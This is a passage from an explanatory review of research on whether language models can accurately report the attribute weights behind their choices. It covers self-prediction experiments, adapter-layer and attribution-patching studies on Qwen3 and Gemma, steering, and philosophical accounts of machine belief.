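The result shows that some internal signals can reach a model's reports. But an injection is a brief disturbance from outside, whereas an attribute weight is a lasting part of how the model normally chooses, so there may be nothing odd to notice. To report a weight, a model must also identify the attribute and say how large the weight is. Models are poor even at identification. *Can LLMs Introspect?* recounts Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect an injection but can't identify the concept, and tend to guess common words such as "apple".

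### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers can also test self-knowledge by asking a model what it would do. In 2024 Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether a number it gave would be odd or even. They trained a second model to predict the first from the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to suggest that the first model had access to information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

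A model can predict its own answers better than another model does without having privileged access to its internal states. It resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it can predict its answer by working out what it would say. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* notes that Song and colleagues, in a study of grammar, found that similarity between models largely explained an apparent advantage of this kind. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed overall.

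In *Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues tested models without training them to predict themselves. In one task, the researchers collected three sets of probabilities for each of 196 ethical dilemmas with two possible actions.

1. The model reasons step by step and then gives its probability of taking each action. The average over ten runs is the target, p.
2. Without reasoning, the model predicts what its future self will conclude after reasoning. This gives p′.
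3. Without reasoning, the model simply answers the dilemma. This "gut" answer gives p*.

They measure how far the second and third are from the target using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. Suppose a model gives action A a probability of 80% after reasoning, having predicted that it would give 70%, and its gut answer is 50%. The divergence from the reasoned answer is then about 0.03 for the prediction and 0.19 for the gut answer, so the prediction contains information about the reasoned answer that the gut answer lacks. On average, GPT 5.2's predictions also diverged much less from its reasoned answers than its gut answers did.

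Naphade and colleagues also report that models predict themselves better than other models predict them (p = 0.021). That result pools the dilemmas with three other tasks, including guessing a secret word from the model's own clues. The dilemmas also favour self-prediction because, to make them hard, the researchers kept only those on which three models disagreed. One model's opinion is then a poor guide to another's, so a model could predict itself better than other models do just by giving its own opinion.

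The comparison with the gut answer doesn't have this flaw, but it may not show self-access either. The prediction prompt mentions detailed reasoning, which could make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers' own analysis of Qwen3-32B fits this explanation. When predicting, the model spread its attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to the kind of broad analysis that step-by-step reasoning would produce. They could distinguish self-access from more careful consideration by asking the model for a careful answer without mentioning its future self.

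The target is also a stated probability rather than a count of choices. The model predicts the number it will write after reasoning, which may not match how often it would take the action.

This method could be useful for attribute weights if the target is the model's real choice frequencies. In the invented drug example, the model chooses drug A about 62% of the time, or 43% if A's safety drops by one step. The log-odds of choosing A therefore fall by about 0.8, which is the weight on safety. A model that predicted both percentages correctly would reveal this weight without describing it. It would not show that it could state the weight when asked, and it might have reached the percentages by considering each pair of drugs in turn.

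### What someone who relies on reported weights needs

Reports from the 100-chooser experiment may not meet the standard of Song and colleagues, because an outsider could ask the model to make choices and estimate the weights from them, as Singh and colleagues point out in a footnote.

A rough calculation shows how few choices the outsider would need. Suppose the outsider subtracts the rejected option's attributes from the chosen option's each time, then adds up the results to estimate the weights. Assume that the choices follow the weights exactly, and that the differences between options are independent, bell-shaped and on a common scale. With d attributes and n choices, the expected correlation between the estimated and true weights is about:

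r = √( n / (n + πd/2 − 1) )

With five attributes, this gives 0.36 after one choice, 0.55 after three and 0.77 after ten. GPT-4o's reports, each the average of ten answers, had a correlation of 0.54 before training on accurate reports and 0.74 afterwards. An outsider who saw ten choices would therefore learn clearly more than from the untrained reports and about as much as from the trained ones. The models' real choices are less regular than the calculation assumes, so the outsider would need to see more of them. And if a single answer is nearly as accurate as the average of ten, one answer from the model would be more accurate than an outsider's estimate from one choice.

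When a model's choices are easy to collect, it makes sense to collect them regardless of its self-reports. Self-reports are more useful when choices are scarce, for example when a model handles one large negotiation that nobody can rerun with different terms.

Most users do not need a model to meet the strictest standard. For example, a bank that wants to know how heavily a model counts an applicant's existing debt needs a figure that matches the model's decisions, including those on unusual applications. Whether the model represents its own weighting as a weighting matters to someone who wants to know if models have anything like human self-awareness, but not to the bank.

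Grounding, however, affects whether the figure stays correct. A stored description could be accurate when the bank checks it but wrong after the developer's next update, if the update changes how the model treats debt but not the description. Unless the bank has evidence that the report depends on the weight, it has to compare the two again after every update.

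## Where decisions and reports come from inside the network

A bank would have more reason to trust a reported weight after an update if it knew that the report and the lending decisions depended on the same thing inside the model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, published in October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau look for this shared cause. They train open models to choose for fictional characters with random attribute weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and compare the parts of the network that matter for choosing with those that matter for reporting. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are accurate and grounded.

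### Layers and adapters

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer takes the internal activity that earlier layers produced, adds to it and passes the result on. The model computes the scores for the next token from the final layer's output. The main model in the study, Qwen3-32B, has 64 layers and about 32 billion parameters. Information that first appears at layer 50 can still affect the answer, but layer 30 can't use it because layer 30 has already run.

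The researchers freeze all of these parameters and train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. Most of a layer's computation is multiplying its input by large grids of numbers, called matrices. The adapter adds a correction to each matrix, built from two much thinner matrices. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million entries, but a correction of the size used here (rank 8) needs only 80,000 numbers. Everything the model learns about the characters' random preferences is in the adapter, so researchers can remove part of it and see what the model loses.

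### Good choices come before good reports

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on choices for 100 characters. At various points, they estimated the weights in use from 16 choices per character and compared these estimates with the average of 24 reports.

| Training step | Fit between choices and target weights | Fit between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

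The training data contained no reports, so the model learned to describe its preferences only by practising choices. But it learned to choose long before it could say which preferences guided its choices. At step 1,000, an observer could not have told from the choices alone that the reports were poor.

The reports had been better before training. All but the smallest of the untrained models described their preferences more accurately than chance, probably because they used common sense both to choose and to report. Training replaced the sensible preferences with random ones, and the reports took much longer than the choices to match the new preferences.

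The final 0.83 averages separate correlations for each character, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's pooled 0.54. The run was also the best of 15 that the researchers tried with different training settings, and report accuracy was one of the two criteria they used to rank the runs. This result shows that accurate reports can emerge from training on choices alone, but not that they usually do.

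When the researchers let the same checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) reason before answering, report accuracy stayed fairly high throughout, with no early drop, although this comes from a single run. So the information may have been available at step 1,000 if the model could write something first. One possible reason is that each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, which gives the early layers access to what the late layers computed. The model may also have worked through a few hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

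### Smaller models and a second family

In an earlier comparison without this tuning, Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, with a fit of about 0.9, but only the largest began to recover its initial report accuracy.

The 4B and 8B models did worse, because their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. For example, a model that tends to choose noisy hotels for a character tends to report that noise counts against a hotel. The preference weights are random, so a model with no information about them should show a correlation around zero. A reliably negative correlation suggests that some information about the preference reaches the report, but with the sign reversed.

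Atkinson and colleagues say they can't explain it, but they speculate that training creates two kinds of stored preference, one in early layers that supports accurate reports and one in late layers that produces reversed ones, and that the smaller models have only the late-layer kind.

They also repeated the training on two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. In 15 runs with different settings, only the 31B model combined good choices (0.9 or more) with good reports (0.8 or more). In every other run with good choices, report accuracy was at most 0.3. Reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, so the delay before reports become accurate may be particular to Qwen3. In both families, only large models succeeded, but neither comparison included a thorough search for the settings that suit each size, so a smaller model might still succeed with different training.

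### Preferences move to earlier layers

To find where the preferences were stored, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from progressively more layers, starting from either the first or the last, and checked when the model lost the preferences. If removing it from the first 30 layers barely affects the model's choices but removing it from the first 40 ruins them, something essential lies between layers 30 and 40.

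The step-3,000 model lost its preferences 5 to 6 layers earlier than the step-1,000 model did. The researchers suggest that the network already had machinery for putting information into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. A Gemma 31B adapter that reported accurately also stored its preferences early.

But the two checkpoints differ by 2,000 steps of training, which could have changed many things besides location. A better test is to control the location, which the researchers did with Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately when they trained all its layers.

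| Layers of Qwen3-14B with an adapter | Report accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 40 | Poor |
| Only the first 10, 15 or 20 | Markedly better |
| All except the first 5, 10 or 15 | Negative |
| All except the first 20, 25, 30 or 35 | About zero |

Restricting training to early layers improved the reports, while the fit of the choices still reached at least 0.75. Smaller adapter size doesn't explain the improvement, because small adapters in late layers didn't help (last two rows). Making early layers available isn't enough either, because an adapter that skipped only the first five layers could still use layers 10 to 20, yet its reports were reversed (third row). Training seems to put the preferences in late layers when those layers are trainable, at least in this model.

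In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues found something similar in a different task. They trained Gemma 3 12B on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, such as one that computes 3x + 2, then asked the model to describe the function. It almost always failed with an adapter on every layer, but often succeeded with an adapter on a single early or middle layer. They thought the smaller adapter probably helped by overfitting less. In the character experiment, however, small late adapters failed, which counts against that explanation.

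The same paper gives a simple explanation of how models come to report an attitude to risk. The adapter adds almost the same pattern of activity whatever the text is about. In a model trained to avoid risk, this pattern corresponds to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". A general push towards caution would affect both the model's choices and its answers to questions about them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that the smallest possible adapter (rank 1) on a single layer was enough for Gemma 2 9B to describe its trained taste for risk correctly in every response.

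However, some of the questions were as simple as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a push towards the concept of risk could make a model answer "risk" without reporting anything about itself. A constant push also can't explain the reports about characters, because the same adapter has to make one character like noise and another dislike it. Its effect must depend on which character the model is choosing for.

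### Scoring each component

Early storage means choices and reports could use the same information. To find out whether they do, the researchers had to measure how much each part of the adapter contributes to each task.

The standard method for finding where a decision comes from inside a network is activation patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains it with two example sentences. The model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" with "John". Researchers run the model on the second sentence but copy in one piece of its internal activity from the first. If this changes the answer to "Mary", that piece carries the information about who gave the bag.

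Each piece requires its own run, which is slow for a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output, meaning how much the output changes per small change in each piece:

estimated effect ≈ (new value − old value) × slope

If a piece of activity would go from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. The estimate is good if the slope stays roughly constant between the two values. Nanda treats the method as a fast way to find promising components, which researchers should then check with real interventions.

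Atkinson and colleagues apply this to the adapter by comparing the model with the adapter off and on. Because the slope changes along the way, they turn the adapter up in seven steps and average the results. They do this once for choices and once for reports, so every component gets two scores. Then they calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists:

similarity = Σdᵢrᵢ / ( √Σdᵢ² × √Σrᵢ² )

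Here dᵢ is a component's score for decisions and rᵢ is its score for reports. The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The scores below are invented.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Similarity to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 4 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reports that use much the same components | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Reports that mostly use another component | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.06 |

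The calculation does not take the report's meaning into account, so in principle it would work just as well on a report in a language that nobody could read.

### Thirty-two matched pairs

The researchers needed many models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. They froze the step-1,000 and step-3,000 models, then taught each of them one new character at a time by training a second, smaller adapter for only 24 steps. Each pair of adapters, one for each starting model, learned the same character from the same data. The researchers kept the 32 pairs in which both models chose well and report accuracy was below 0.3 for the early model and above 0.9 for the late one.

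The average similarity between the scores for decisions and reports was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). When the researchers picked ten pairs at random instead of using the selection rules, the difference was still 0.21.

Layer 38 matters most for reporting in both the accurate and the inaccurate models. It also matters most for choosing in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate models layer 49 matters most for choosing. The inaccurate models seem to produce their reports from a point in the network that comes before most of the preference information.

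The two groups overlap a lot, though. The standard deviation is 0.26 among the accurate models and 0.10 among the inaccurate ones. If similarity followed a bell curve in each group, a random accurate model would have a higher similarity than a random inaccurate one about 82% of the time. A similarity above 0.28 would be strong evidence of accuracy, because only about 2% of inaccurate models would exceed that value. But about 41% of accurate models would fall below it, so a low similarity would be only weak evidence that a particular model is inaccurate. Atkinson and colleagues therefore claim to distinguish the groups, not individual models.

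Another weakness of the design is that all 32 accurate models share one starting point and all 32 inaccurate models share the other. Anything else that changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could therefore have raised the similarity in all the accurate models, and adding more pairs from the same two starting points would not rule this out.

Another analysis avoids this problem by staying within the step-1,000 model, which reported some of its 100 characters' preferences much better than others. Reports were more accurate for characters with a higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The confidence interval runs from 0.006 to 0.375, so it barely excludes zero. The result is in the expected direction but far weaker than the comparison between groups.

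### The causal check

Attribution scores are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues tested them by switching parts of the adapters on and off. They ranked an adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the full adapter's effect on the other task this restored. If choices and reports use the same matrices, switching on the ones that matter most for choosing should also restore much of the effect on reporting, and vice versa.

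Inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. Even randomly chosen matrices restored more of the effect in the accurate models, which also suggests that the two tasks share more components in those models.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper for a shared cause because it comes from interventions. But it compares models from the same two starting points, and switching a matrix on is a crude intervention. It shows that the matrix matters for both tasks, but the matrix could contain separate information for each.

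Zou and colleagues were more precise with injected concepts, changing the reported position by redirecting only one or two components. Nobody has yet done this for an attribute weight.

### One stored preference with two uses

*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the possibility that accurate reports come from a stored self-description. For the accurate models as a group, these results make it unlikely that the reports come from a description entirely separate from whatever drives the choices. If they did, the two tasks should not share so many components.

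It is also possible that training stores "this character likes noise" in one place, and that the network looks it up both when it chooses and when it reports. The report would then have the same source as the choice, but the model would not be observing its own decision, and it could give the report without making one.

Such a report is grounded as a description of the preference, because the stored preference causes it, but not as a description of how the model reached a particular decision, because nothing in that decision affects the report. The bank would mostly be satisfied with a grounded description of the preference, since an update that changed the stored preference would change the decisions and the report together. The report would still leave out anything that enters later in the process, such as a bias towards the first option.

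The evidence also comes from an unusually simple case. Each character has exactly five preference weights, which combine linearly, and the researchers put them all in a small adapter that can be switched off. A deployed model's native preferences may be spread across the whole network, leaving no version without them for comparison.

### The correct confabulator

Some of the accurate models had a low similarity between choosing and reporting. This could be a measurement failure, since the method covers only the small second adapter and would miss anything the two tasks share in the frozen model underneath. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model may instead be a "correct confabulator", meaning that its reports are accurate but come from a mechanism unrelated to its choices.

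People can do this too. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* gives the example of someone who correctly says they are using the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind), but only because they read in a popular psychology book that people generally use it. They didn't notice themselves using it, and they would say the same thing when they weren't using it.

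Atkinson and colleagues did not change the preferences of their low-similarity models and then question the models again, so it is unknown whether any of these models are confabulators.

### Preferences that nobody trained in

The shared components appeared only after long training on choices, so models may not have them for other preferences. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied four open models without fine-tuning them. They added patterns to the models' internal activity, a technique called steering, and measured the effect on the models' choices in two gambling games and their answers to two questionnaires.

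Patterns derived from the models' own choices in a game changed how much risk the models took in all 16 tests, but had little effect on their questionnaire answers. Patterns derived from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the choices in none. The researchers then combined one pattern of each kind, with opposite signs, to make a model report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. They conclude that agreement between reports and behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

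Part of this separation may arise because the questionnaires ask about personality and risky activities in general, not about the games. Patterns derived from one game (turning cards or pumping up a balloon) also kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so there is little reason to expect them to change what a model says about its character. The models may have no general attitude to risk for a questionnaire to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices can strengthen a weak link, which fits the change Atkinson and colleagues saw between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

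Native preferences can have a cause that researchers can find. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and looked for a pattern of activity that predicted how much it favoured each one. The pattern's predictions for new tasks correlated with the model's preferences at 0.87. When they added the pattern to the model's activity on one task and subtracted it on the other, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task got the addition. Random patterns of the same size had no effect. This steering worked best around layer 23, but it did not work on the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, so the finding may not extend to other models.

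Gilg and colleagues did not ask Gemma how heavily it weighs the attributes of a task. Because a pattern controls the choice, researchers could now test such reports for a native preference. They could use the pattern to shift how much Gemma favours a kind of task and then, in a separate conversation with the same pattern in place, ask what it prefers. They would also need to check that the pattern doesn't just make Gemma describe whatever it is applied to more favourably. This pattern might, because it also responds more strongly to true statements than to false ones.

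## Arbitrary behaviour, local priorities and articulated belief

Gilg and colleagues use the word "preference" for what drives Gemma's choices between tasks. Freedman and Toni use "superficial belief" for a similar regularity in choices between drugs, policies and software. They place it between arbitrary behaviour and fully articulated belief, and describe the priorities behind it as probabilistic and local. "Belief" is harder to define than "probabilistic" and "local", which have fairly exact meanings.

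### What "probabilistic" and "local" mean

In the invented drug example, the weights give the model a 62% chance of choosing drug A. Nobody could distinguish this tendency from a coin toss by looking at a single answer. Over 100 answers, the model would choose A about 62 times, give or take five. A coin would land heads about 50 times, and a model following a rule such as "always take the more effective drug" would choose A every time.

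Even with fixed weights, the model's answers should therefore vary. If the model answers this question twelve times, the chance that all twelve agree is about 0.3%. Even if it leaned 84 to 16 towards A, the chance would be only about 12%. Freedman and Toni found that the twelve answers to a problem seldom agreed exactly, and they cite this as a reason not to call the priorities fixed, but fixed weights could produce the same result.

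Behaviour is arbitrary when the odds don't follow the attributes. The percentages below show how often four invented choosers answer "A".

| Chooser | Original pair | Drug A's safety drops to low | Original pair with the letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 62% | 43% | 38% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lean towards the letter A | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Unrelated lean for each pair | 62% | 80% | 38% |

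The last chooser is the hardest to spot. It favours the same drug whichever letter labels it, so reordering the options doesn't change its choice. But it favours a drug more when that drug becomes less safe, and weights fitted to its answers would fail to predict its choices between new pairs.

The priorities are "local" because the evidence for them is limited to the setting in which they were measured. Freedman and Toni fitted separate weights for each combination of theme, model and thinking mode. The weights from drug choices can't be used to predict software choices, because software has no efficacy or safety rating to multiply them by. Policies do have a safety rating, but safety may not mean the same thing for a community as for a patient. The goal in the prompt matters too, since a drug's durability might count for much less over the next month than over the next five years.

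The priorities might still carry over. All the themes use the same underlying pairs of profiles, so a researcher could test this by matching efficacy with effectiveness and safety with safety, then checking how many policy choices the drug weights predict. Freedman and Toni don't report such a test.

### Belief as an outward pattern

Freedman and Toni take the idea of superficial belief from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that whether something believes a proposition depends entirely on readily observed facts about it, not on the brain or program underneath. For example, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and think less of a friend's taste for buying them. This pattern only has to hold when other things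 are equal, so a believer might still keep quiet in front of a friend who is proud of a new pair.

Schwitzgebel argues partly from intuition. If an alien with completely different insides recoiled from dungarees in all these ways, most people would say it believed they were hideous. His other, practical argument is that people care about beliefs because they want to know how someone will act, feel and reason. If they had different words for the beliefs of humans and aliens, they would soon need a third word for what the two had in common.

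Some critics call this account of belief unscientific because it ignores the mechanism that produces belief. Schwitzgebel replies that the human mechanism would explain only human belief, and that making it part of the definition would rule out machines and aliens as believers, whatever they did.

Freedman and Toni's version is narrower than Schwitzgebel's own, which counts conscious experience as part of the surface. For machines that may not be conscious, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*", which drops that requirement. A language model believes* a proposition, P, if it:

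- consistently affirms P when asked about it;
- often affirms P, or writes things that fit it, when P is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies P or claims not to know;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from P when they matter;
- keeps doing all this unless it gets evidence against P.

Let P be "efficacy matters more than safety for patients' outcomes over five years". The drug choices are evidence about the fourth condition, because choosing a more effective drug over a safer one is a conclusion that P supports. The attributes that models name are weaker evidence about the first condition, because a model can name the decisive attribute in one case without affirming a general claim. Freedman and Toni did not ask the models about P, test whether P affected their other reasoning or give them evidence against it.

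Schwitzgebel would probably not count a 62% tendency to favour drug A as a belief* that it is better. In 2025, ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse, and Schwitzgebel doubted that it had a belief* about which was better. But a superficialist could distinguish a model's answer from the weight it gives each consideration. A model might have no settled view on whether A is better than B, yet have a stable disposition to count efficacy for more than safety.

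The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko shares the view that beliefs have no hidden essence, but thinks Schwitzgebel sets too low a standard for belief. *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* argues that a superficialist needs a way to say that a system only seems to believe things. Posłajko's example is a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner, which answers questions, argues for its answers and finds its way around, but has no motivations or plans of its own. Posłajko would doubt that it has beliefs, because its dispositions are not part of a rich enough web. A model that picks drugs to meet a goal stated in the prompt has shown even less of such a web than this robot.

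### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's stable beliefs. A researcher can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if the one they pick happens. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change everything inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and guides what the model writes. They propose four standards for counting such a representation as a belief, which it can meet to varying degrees.

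| Standard | What it requires | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | True beliefs should help to explain the model's success |
| Coherence | The marks roughly obey logic and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased | Otherwise it is unclear what the model believes |
| Uniformity | The same method can read the marks on any subject | Researchers can then read beliefs about subjects they did not use to develop the method |
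| Use | The marks affect what the model writes in the way beliefs should | Beliefs guide action |

Herrmann and Levinstein think neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself. One earlier method identified true sentences with high accuracy, but its test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A representation of what most Westerners believe could also look accurate and coherent without representing truth.

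Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and observing how the model behaves. Suppose they shift a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards. They found internal patterns in large models that tracked truth well, and changing these patterns reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate. The patterns were consistent across subjects when the researchers used varied data to find them.

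Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet these standards and be acceptance rather than belief. To accept something is to treat it as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An engineer who thinks a bridge is probably sound might still treat it as unsafe when a crowd is about to cross. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe behaviour in many contexts, because reading internal activity is too coarse a method to distinguish the two. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

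The four standards are hard to apply to attribute weights. Accuracy requires a right answer, and Freedman and Toni chose questions that don't have one. Fitted weights satisfy coherence too easily because they are numbers. If efficacy has a larger weight than safety, and safety has a larger weight than durability, then efficacy must outrank durability. To test whether the model itself is coherent, researchers would have to estimate each comparison from separate questions. Uniformity would require the same internal state to affect both drug and policy choices.

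Use, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, is easier to test. The pattern in Gemma meets it for choices between tasks, since changing the pattern changes which task the model picks. Freedman and Toni tested only behaviour, and they accept that their results fall short of those standards.

### Which tests each state must pass

Six tests help to separate the three states. The last column gives the results for attribute weights.

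| Test | Arbitrary behaviour | Local priority | Articulated belief | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights predict new choices better than simple rules | Fails | Must pass | Must pass | Passed for drugs, policies and software |
| Irrelevant attributes have little effect | May pass | Must pass | Must pass | Passed for packaging symmetry and label borders |
| The weights survive reordering | May pass | Must pass | Must pass | Partly tested; order changes many close choices |
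| The priority carries over to other kinds of decision | Fails | Need not pass | Must pass where the belief is relevant | Hardly tested |
| The model can report it | Fails | Need not pass | Must pass | Partly passed |
| The model uses it in other reasoning | Fails | Need not pass | Must pass | Not tested |

A model can fail the first test without choosing arbitrarily. If it counted every attribute equally, its choices would be orderly, but it would have no priorities, and fitted weights would predict its choices no better than the equal-weights rule.

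The third test concerns the weights, so individual answers may still change. More repeatable answers can also be a worse guide to how a model chooses. When Freedman and Toni had models score each attribute instead of choosing, two sets of scores for the same problem implied the same choice 84% of the time, compared with 73% agreement between direct choices. But the most common choice implied by the scores matched the behavioural model in 74% of problems, compared with 87% for direct choices.

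The nearest results on the fourth test are discouraging. The internal patterns that Kocielnik and colleagues derived from one gambling game lost most of their effect in another. In the moral dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues, the rank of privacy depended on whether it concerned people or AI systems. Neither study used weights from one kind of decision to predict another.

For the sixth test, researchers could tell a model that it can pay to measure just one property of a new drug more precisely. If the model believes efficacy matters most, it should usually choose efficacy, provided the properties are equally uncertain and cost the same to measure. Researchers could also ask it to criticise a doctor who chose the safer drug. If the priority appears only when the model has to answer A or B, it is local in a very narrow sense.

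### Belief or preference

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts a talk about medical decisions by language models. An audience member objected to the word "beliefs", and the speaker replied that it isn't clear what people believe either, or that their beliefs are consistent. The speaker was using the models' stated beliefs to infer what the models wanted, much as Yamin and colleagues did with diagnoses.

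The drug prompt states a goal, so a weight can express a belief about what serves that goal. A model that puts efficacy above safety may believe that better efficacy does more for patients over five years. Evidence about drugs could show that this belief is wrong. Without a goal, a weight looks more like a preference. For example, someone can know the exact return and risk of two portfolios and still have to decide how much risk to accept.

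Even when the prompt gives a goal, a model's weight on safety combines its factual beliefs with its priorities, because the prompt doesn't specify how much a side effect counts against a patient's outcome. Suppose one model believes that a one-step improvement in safety prevents four serious side effects per thousand patients, and each one prevented adds 0.2 to its log-odds of choosing the drug. Another believes that the same improvement prevents eight, and each adds 0.1. Both models have a weight of 0.8 on safety and make the same choices, though they disagree about the facts and about how bad a side effect is.

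A researcher could separate beliefs from preferences by changing one at a time. If the prompt said that drugs with low and high safety ratings differ by only one mild side effect per thousand patients, the weight on safety should shrink if it came from beliefs about side effects, but would probably remain if it came from a liking for the word "safety". The researcher could also keep the facts and change the goal to comfort in the first month. Freedman and Toni kept the goal fixed within each theme and supplied no such evidence, so their weights could reflect either beliefs or preferences.

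Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, separate beliefs from goals by telling the model what each mistake costs. They use three domains: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each has 500 cases, and each model answers 16 questions about every case. Three ask how likely something is and 13 ask for a decision. For decisions with stated costs, thresholds or betting odds, they use this formula:

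log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

Here z is the model's degree of belief, which Smolin and Wilder infer from its answers, and τ is the probability above which acting is worthwhile. If missing a disease is r times as bad as an unnecessary test, τ is 1/(r + 1). The parameter α is a general bias towards acting, and β measures how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold.

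Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to a patient having kidney disease, with α = 0 and β = 3. If missing the disease is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the threshold is 33% and the model orders the test about 1% of the time. If missing it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5% and the model orders the test about 90% of the time, even though it still assigns the disease a 10% probability.

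For the most capable models, one degree of belief per case was enough to predict the answers well. The predictions typically ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. They remained accurate for a new framing of the decision and for a domain that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were less predictable, especially in new settings, and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet.

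The best models could also report these beliefs. Their answer to one question about probability had over 90% of the predictive value of all their other answers combined. Beliefs about facts therefore come much closer to passing the last three tests in the table than attribute weights do. They are also easier to report, because the model only has to give one probability about the current case.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can depend on the particular reasoning it produces. They had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If a model reasons before choosing, a 62% tendency to choose drug A might therefore mean that it settles firmly on A in 62% of conversations and on B in the rest, rather than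 leaning mildly towards A in all of them.

### The thermostat objection

Logistic regression will fit any system that responds regularly to its inputs. Imagine a heater with sensors for temperature and humidity that responds more strongly to cold than to damp. Someone could record when it switches on, fit a weight to each input and conclude that it prioritises warmth over dryness. Nobody would say that the heater believes warmth is more important, so it's fair to ask why weights fitted to a language model's choices should be evidence of what it believes.

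Good predictions don't answer this objection, because the heater would be easy to predict too. Irrelevant features such as the colour of the walls also wouldn't affect it.

Smolin and Wilder face a more general version of the problem, because with no limits on the formula, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, 16 yes-or-no answers can form 65,536 patterns. If each pattern had its own number between 0 and 1, a formula that converted each number back into its pattern would fit perfectly, whatever the model had done. Smolin and Wilder prevent this by requiring the probability of acting to rise steadily with the degree of belief. But the heater also meets that requirement, since it becomes steadily more likely to switch on as the room gets colder.

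A superficialist can reply that the heater's pattern of behaviour is real but much too thin to count as belief. From the heater's "belief" that the room is cold, we can predict only that it will switch on, whereas from someone's belief that dungarees are hideous, we can predict what they will buy, what they will say and what they will think of their friends. The most capable models are closer to the person in their beliefs about facts, because a belief inferred from one kind of question predicts other kinds of decisions.

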